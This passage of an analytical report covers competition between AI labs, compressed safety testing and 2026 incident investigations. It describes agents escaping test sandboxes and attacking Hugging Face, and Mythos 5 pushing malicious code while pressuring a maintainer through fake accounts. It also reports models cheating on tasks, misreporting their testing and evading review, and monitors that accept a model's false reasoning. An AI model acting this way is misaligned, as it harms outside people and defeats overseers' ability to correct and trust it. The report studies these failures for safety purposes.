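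Fudenberg and Koh also found that greater danger can make firms more careful. If the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. If the risk is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be stable, so expectations matter a lot. If the risk is high enough, the firms will not both keep racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a game where an unsafe winner bears the loss from a disaster. Two safe players earn 59 points each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 121.6 points on average if no disaster happens, and nothing if one does. Unsafe development against a safe rival is therefore the better choice only if the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, since 121.6 × (1 − 0.515) is about 59. But a safe player facing an unsafe rival earns only 5.4 points, so when both players are unsafe, neither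 gains by switching to safe development unless the risk exceeds about 92%. When the risk is between 51.5% and 92%, both players can get stuck in a race that neither would have started against a safe rival. In the experiment, people who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

A disaster that hits everyone may not have this restraining effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from catastrophe is identical in every player's payoff and cancels out, so even a much worse catastrophe would not give anyone a reason to wait. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also share the disaster, but each can make it less likely by slowing down, which is the main reason the results differ. A company that thinks its rivals will cause the disaster anyway gains little safety by holding back.

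*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about crowded races. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, a larger share goes to speed. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing."

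Competition can also improve safety if customers pay for accidents. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes economists' long-standing argument that markets reward safe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build services on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost these firms money, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because other firms keep part of the benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to failures that a business will notice and pay for. These are probably not the failures that worried Armstrong and his co-authors.

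Competition can make developers release products either too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that are each liable for part of any harm they cause. Each can release a product immediately or test it first. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe. At moderate risk, both firms may release too soon. At higher risk, each may wait for the other to find out, so fewer products appear than would be best for the two firms together. At still higher risk, neither releases early, with or without competition. Well-designed liability can align the firms' joint interests with society's, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other.

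The models also differ on how much one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a company that can credibly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In his calculation, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less.

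Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted how strongly the labs in his calculation respond to competition until they raced at the speed he had assumed. The calculation therefore estimates how much a common rule might achieve if real labs race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

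## What is documented about testing, review and staffing at AI labs

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days. AI labs and outside evaluators have since published a good deal about how they test, but most of it comes from the labs themselves or from evaluators who depend on them for access. Some of the most serious claims come from anonymous sources.

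### How long testers had

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI's safety testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while some testers of newer models had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that a former OpenAI researcher had recently warned of an arms race.

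OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It may have been partly right, since a tester who can run thousands of automated conversations in a week may learn more than one who spends a month typing. But automated tests cover only problems that somebody has already thought of, and the extra months with GPT-4 seem to have helped testers find others.

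Later that year OpenAI gave at least one outside group more information. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this a big step forward. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases in which the model had cheated on its tasks.

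Anthropic is the best-documented case for 2026. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

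METR's ten days are not comparable with the six months for GPT-4, because METR was one outside group that already knew Anthropic's earlier models well, and the six months covered everyone who tested GPT-4. Labs also release models much more often now. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.6, from early February 2026, with four new models by 9 June: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A lab that tested each model for six months could keep up that pace only by testing several models at once.

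Much less is public about testing times at Google, Meta and xAI. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, but xAI did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, so it contains little about how long they test a model before releasing it.

### Which version they tested

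The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models rather than the final ones, according to the blog post *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*. OpenAI called the versions "basically identical". That could well be true of a given model, but OpenAI can only be sure if it tests both versions.

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, which are copies saved at different points in its training. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot achieved on each test of dangerous abilities. Some of these snapshots had no safety training, because testers can't measure how much a model knows about biological weapons if it refuses to discuss them.

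This is a cautious way to measure what a model can do. If one snapshot scores 70 on a biology test and the released version scores 65, the lab plans for 70. But tests of how the model behaves, such as whether it misleads users or whether its safeguards hold, need to be run on the final version, because a score from an old snapshot is weak evidence of the released model's behavior.

Most of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come from the final model. The main exceptions are in chemistry and biology. Experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, trials with human participants and the automated tests on known weapons all used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final one, but expected the two to have broadly similar abilities.

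Lack of time probably explains part of this. One trial used five teams of three people and another used ten chemists, and a lab that waited for its final model before recruiting such people would have to delay the release. But Anthropic could easily have run the automated tests on both versions, which would have shown whether its assumption was right. JPL made a similar assumption when it flew Deep Space 2 with batteries from a batch that nobody had impact-tested.

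Outside testers may also get an early version. METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a reference page titled *METR*.

### Tests that the model helped to run

The Opus 4.6 system card contains the clearest admission of time pressure. Anthropic's staff used the model to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and "fix issues under time pressure". The company noted that a misaligned model could influence its own test results this way. It also warned that while development schedules stay compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

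Anthropic thought the risk from Opus 4.6 was small, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is slightly circular, since Anthropic presumably gathered some of its evidence with software the model had helped to repair. Anthropic had other grounds, including its experience with similar models, but the problem will grow as models do more of the work. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

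Ordinary carelessness is a more immediate worry than sabotage. The Mythos 5 card gives examples of mistakes the model made while working for Anthropic's staff. The model said it had tested some work end to end when it had not, and it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. It also tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic chose these examples to show where the model fell short of its researchers, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs. The card also describes the model strengthening a set of safety tests after a single request, work that would have taken a person much longer.

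The tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic once used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. The model had also reached the top of Anthropic's existing cybersecurity tests.

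METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR concluded that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

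Good measurement takes time even when a suitable test exists. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). A rushed tester who used only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

### Reports and reviews that came later

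Anthropic had promised to assess the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work or the company's own. It prepared a report on this risk for the launch but published it a few days afterwards, on 10 February 2026. METR (2026) published its outside review of the report on 12 March, about five weeks after the launch. By then METR had examined two versions of the report and expected Anthropic to update the public one. The review may have improved the report, but it came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

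Before the launch, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote up their findings on the model's capabilities, a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised those findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. This process is better than having a project manager chair his own reviews, as happened on Mars '98. But all these people worked for Anthropic, and the chief executive also has to consider the company's sales.

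Other labs have published system cards late or not at all. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as what it called an experimental version and published a card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. A late card does not prove that the testing was late or poor, but people outside the lab cannot tell until the card is published.

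Outside reviewers also have limited access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not, and the reviewers wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions. METR's blunt criticism of the February report is some evidence that outside reviewers can disagree with a lab in public.

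It is less clear whether anyone checks that the lab has fixed a problem. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

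### Safety staff and computing power

The best-known complaint about resources came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions. When he resigned in 2024, he said that the company's safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalled his criticism when the Financial Times story appeared. Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, which may have affected his account, but his position gave him direct knowledge of what his team had received.

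Safety researchers need computing power to run tests and train experimental models, but it is easy to divert because the same chips can train the next product. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its own computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this allocation as one of three measures that the company thinks the public should be able to follow.

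Outsiders have not confirmed Anthropic's figures. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, such as a lack of time. The split is hard to define because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

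### What the frameworks allow if a rival cuts corners

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. OpenAI revised its framework a few days after the Financial Times report, adding that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

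Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, with the update, OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, contained a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

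One reasonable argument for such clauses is that keeping dangerous help out of Claude or ChatGPT protects few people if anyone can already get it from a rival's model. But a lab using this argument would have to judge in a hurry whether the rival's model is just as dangerous, and it has a financial interest in finding that it is. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's should stop two labs with the same clause from lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, though the whole industry could still settle just above the standard of its least careful member.

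Labs change their thresholds for other reasons too. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its policy by June 2026. It thought one of the revised thresholds would cover several of its past models, so that change at least did not narrow the policy's reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August then described new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent rewriting makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab has kept its promises, even if each change is an improvement.

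### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how fast a leading lab is progressing. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This finding applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers.

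METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The size of the speed-up depends a good deal on the method:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
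| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

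Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution if faster AI development is dangerous, but a company would also do it to protect its trade secrets. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

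The evidence of acceleration is weaker from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration shows up once METR includes models that Anthropic was using internally, so people outside the labs may notice such a change late.

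### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The number mattered because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a lab meets this threshold if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

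*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

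METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the public version left out the most important doubt. Psyche's managers did something similar when they rated many risks yellow and none red. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish the criticism.

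In its stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued that the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### What faster development does to testing

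If models improve twice as fast, 11 weeks bring as much progress as 22 weeks did before. A lab can respond by testing in half the time or by letting models improve more between tests. It can also use AI to speed up testing, and much of the effect on safety depends on how much faster AI can make it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a round of tests takes ten working days. AI can help with six of them by running tests and sorting results, but people need the other four for expert trials, outside review and a decision. If AI makes its part ten times faster, the round takes 4.6 days (0.6 + 4). If development moves at twice its old pace, the round can take up to five days, so this is fast enough. At three times the old pace, the round would have to fit into 3.3 days, but the human part alone takes four. Any step that AI cannot speed up will eventually limit the whole process.

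The step most likely to suffer is the one that requires people to think about unexpected results. Tests also become too easy sooner, so staff have to design new ones more often. Faster research makes it more important to test models before a lab uses them internally, because they may do months of work there before any public release. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use, which a lab that tested only its public releases would not have.

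Outside reviewers can struggle to keep up with changes at AI labs. METR's study of one lab took eleven weeks, and by the time the report came out, Anthropic was about to change its official position.

### Models that labs delayed or held back

Labs do sometimes accept delays. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after internal tests showed the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). This is how a safety framework should work, because OpenAI's own tests found the danger and the company acted on it before release. The delay was short, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

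X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that it also delayed a release for a safety review. These steps are weaker evidence for its checks because they came after one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

Anthropic gave only a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with extra filters on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic acknowledged that it launched Fable 5 sooner by focusing on making the filters catch as much as possible and leaving their precision for later. The filters would therefore block more harmless requests, but they should still have caught the dangerous ones. If a lab has to save time, making its product less convenient is much better than making it less safe.

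Anthropic also publishes a good deal of unflattering information. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that had gone unnoticed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

### How much of this competition explains

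The table separates whether something happened from why it happened. "Documented" means a lab, an evaluator or a named person put it on record. "Unnamed" means it comes from anonymous sources. "Inferred" means the explanation is plausible but nobody involved has given it.

| What happened | Evidence that it happened | Link to haste | Link to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave some testers only days | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed |
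| Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair its own tests | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Anthropic launched Fable 5 with imprecise filters | Documented | Documented | Inferred |
| Some tests of Mythos 5 used an earlier version | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 followed its launch | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| Leike's team sometimes lacked computing power | Documented | None | Inferred |
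| Frameworks allowed weaker safeguards if rivals had them | Documented | None | Documented |
| Anthropic redacted METR's main evidence | Documented | None | Documented |
| Anthropic dropped METR's check on computing power | Documented | None | None |
| The August report understated the speed-up | Documented | None | None |

The labs cite rivals only to explain what they might do in future or what they keep secret. No lab in the table has said on the record that it skipped a test because of a competitor. The lack of such statements is not very reassuring, since NASA's engineers rarely wrote down such reasons either, and a company has more to lose by doing so.

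The table also makes Anthropic look worse than its rivals, mostly because Anthropic has published more about itself. xAI's absence from the table is not evidence that its testing is better.

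## What investigations of AI incidents found

Investigators have published detailed accounts of three AI incidents. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model, and in July 2026 AI agents attacked real people and companies during two separate security tests. Somebody had seen a warning before each incident. Nobody has shown that a deadline or a tight budget caused any of them.

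### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

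OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the positive results despite these concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

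OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, but no test before release measured it. Similarly, Mars Polar Lander's touchdown rule was in the spacecraft's requirements but never reached the people who wrote and tested the software.

The user trial could not fill this gap because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A model that had learned to please people was likely to score well.

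At OpenAI, managers but not testers could have stopped the launch. Only certain safety tests could block a release, and these mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

This rule will be hard to apply because experienced testers can probably find something slightly off in most updates, and OpenAI had made five major ones to GPT-4o in a year. A lab that stopped for every such concern would release very little. But it could at least ask the testers to spend another day working out what was bothering them. After the launch, OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring how people used the model to see that something was wrong.

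OpenAI's post-mortem does not mention a deadline, a shortage of staff or a competitor. The Financial Times had reported that the company was cutting its testing times, but that report came out earlier that month, before this update. No one has shown a link to haste, although OpenAI was the only investigator.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, using tools and carrying out long tasks on their own, inside isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. They got out of these environments, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

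METR investigated with help from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they thought the scoring software would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

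ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Removing the unsolved tasks, or letting the agents give up on them, would have taken away much of the motive. But OpenAI could not have assumed that all of the unsolved tasks were impossible, because a test of the limits of a model's ability needs some tasks that no model has solved yet.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had several earlier chances to intervene:

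| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after fixing the weaknesses it knew about |
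| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

By the end of June, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it, or did not realise that it mattered. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had similar trouble getting their doubts across to people who could act on them. Unlike those doubts, the alert of 27 June went through a formal channel, and its recipients understood much of what was happening. Better reporting would not have helped much with that alert, because the mistake was the decision to carry on.

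For the restart on 7 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the agents had used but did not address their tendency to look for more, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The restart resembles the repair of Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors, when technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the crucial test.

OpenAI also had a check that might have caught the attack, but the company did not use it on these tests. It uses AI to monitor its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. These monitors covered much of the company's training and most of its internal coding agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had studied the attack by then, so the earlier version might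 have done worse.

The on-call staff could have had the test stopped on 27 June, and whoever approved the restart could have refused on 7 July. OpenAI has admitted that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Psyche's managers had instead expected engineers to prove that there was a problem.

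In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

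The state still has to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's own timeline gives the state some support, because by early July the company had good reason to expect its agents to try to get out again. It is less clear that anyone should have foreseen hundreds of them attacking another company together.

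No one has shown a link to haste in this case either. OpenAI gave a technical reason for running the tests with fewer safeguards. Restarting two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service looks hurried, but OpenAI has not said why it moved so quickly. Its technical report also omits most of the company's review of how its staff respond to such incidents, where evidence of pressure would be most likely to appear.

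After the attack, OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These delays are weak evidence of how it weighed safety against speed in June, when stopping a single test would have disrupted its work far less.

### The attack during a British government test

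The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI had given seven models the same kind of challenge across 122 runs, and agents took such action in ten of them. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved an OpenAI model.

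In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 did not have to escape from anything. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It explains in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In this variation on Rasmussen's theory of drift, AISI's practice stayed the same while better models moved the safety boundary towards it.

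Some of the instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

AISI did not monitor the test live, which could have caught the attack early. Its general security system detected unusual outbound data on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Until then, the main protection was a cautious software maintainer who had never agreed to take part in the test.

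OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which gave AISI a warning four days before its own trouble began. The institute could have paused its tests until it had checked what would stop its agents from doing something similar. Its agents had permission to be online, which was a reason for more concern, but it may have seen the two cases as different because OpenAI's agents had broken out of isolation.

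In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered its model's conduct severe. During the original test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so AISI's researchers wanted to know whether it had simply been mistaken.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without any connection to the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so far, and the researchers edited the model's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack:

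| Change to the summary | When asked about the attack | When left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 edits | More often than not called it harmful and against the rules | Kept attacking |
| 16 edits | Called it harmful and against the rules more often still | Attacked in every trial |
| 16 edits and a section telling it not to attack | Not reported | Attacked in 3 of 25 trials |

A simple mistake about who was real can't explain this. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked despite saying that it would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models. A lab that only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would have gotten a reassuring answer, which is a strong argument for testing a model as people will use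 it, on long and difficult tasks with real tools.

The study also gives a reason for caution about monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking its targets were simulated, and a monitor that accepted them would let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident because it would have accepted such arguments. JPL's experts had the same difficulty with Lockheed Martin's account of the lander's software. OpenAI's monitors may have had an easier task because its agents were often quite open about what they were doing.

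Newer Claude models did better in the experiment, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. But Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness that researchers might be testing it, so part of the improvement may disappear when it thinks nobody is. AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment has to prevent harm even when the model does not behave as expected.

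Anthropic reported four similar incidents in its own tests. In each, it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access. The same outside partner had built the tests. To look for more incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

No one has shown that haste contributed to AISI's failure. The institute mentions the speed of AI progress, but that is different from a deadline or a budget cut. AISI has no commercial products or rivals, yet it made much the same mistake as OpenAI by running powerful agents without live monitoring. This kind of failure can therefore happen without commercial competition, though competition may still contribute indirectly, since AISI has to keep up with the models that competing labs produce.

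### What the investigators could see and publish

The Mars boards were not fully independent, since many members of the Casani board were from JPL. METR's team was more independent of OpenAI, but it had much less time and a narrower subject.

| Investigator | Relation to the organisation | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars boards | Worked for NASA or JPL, with some outside members | Interviews, staffing records, review minutes and new hardware tests | NASA and JPL released highly critical reports |
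| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Investigated itself | Its own records | Its own decision |
| METR on Hugging Face | Outside nonprofit, unpaid | Three people on site for a total of six days | OpenAI could redact |
| AISI on Mythos 5 | Investigated its own test of another organisation's model | Unredacted transcripts and the models themselves | Published its own report after sharing findings with Anthropic |
| Anthropic on Mythos 5 | Investigated its own model | Unredacted transcripts | Its own decision |
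| California on OpenAI | State law enforcement | Subpoena | Allegations in a public lawsuit |

Three people working on site for six days can do at most 18 person-days of work. The much larger Stephenson board took nearly four weeks to produce its first report alone, on the loss of one spacecraft. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined. The warning in late May and the decision to carry on in June both came before that period.

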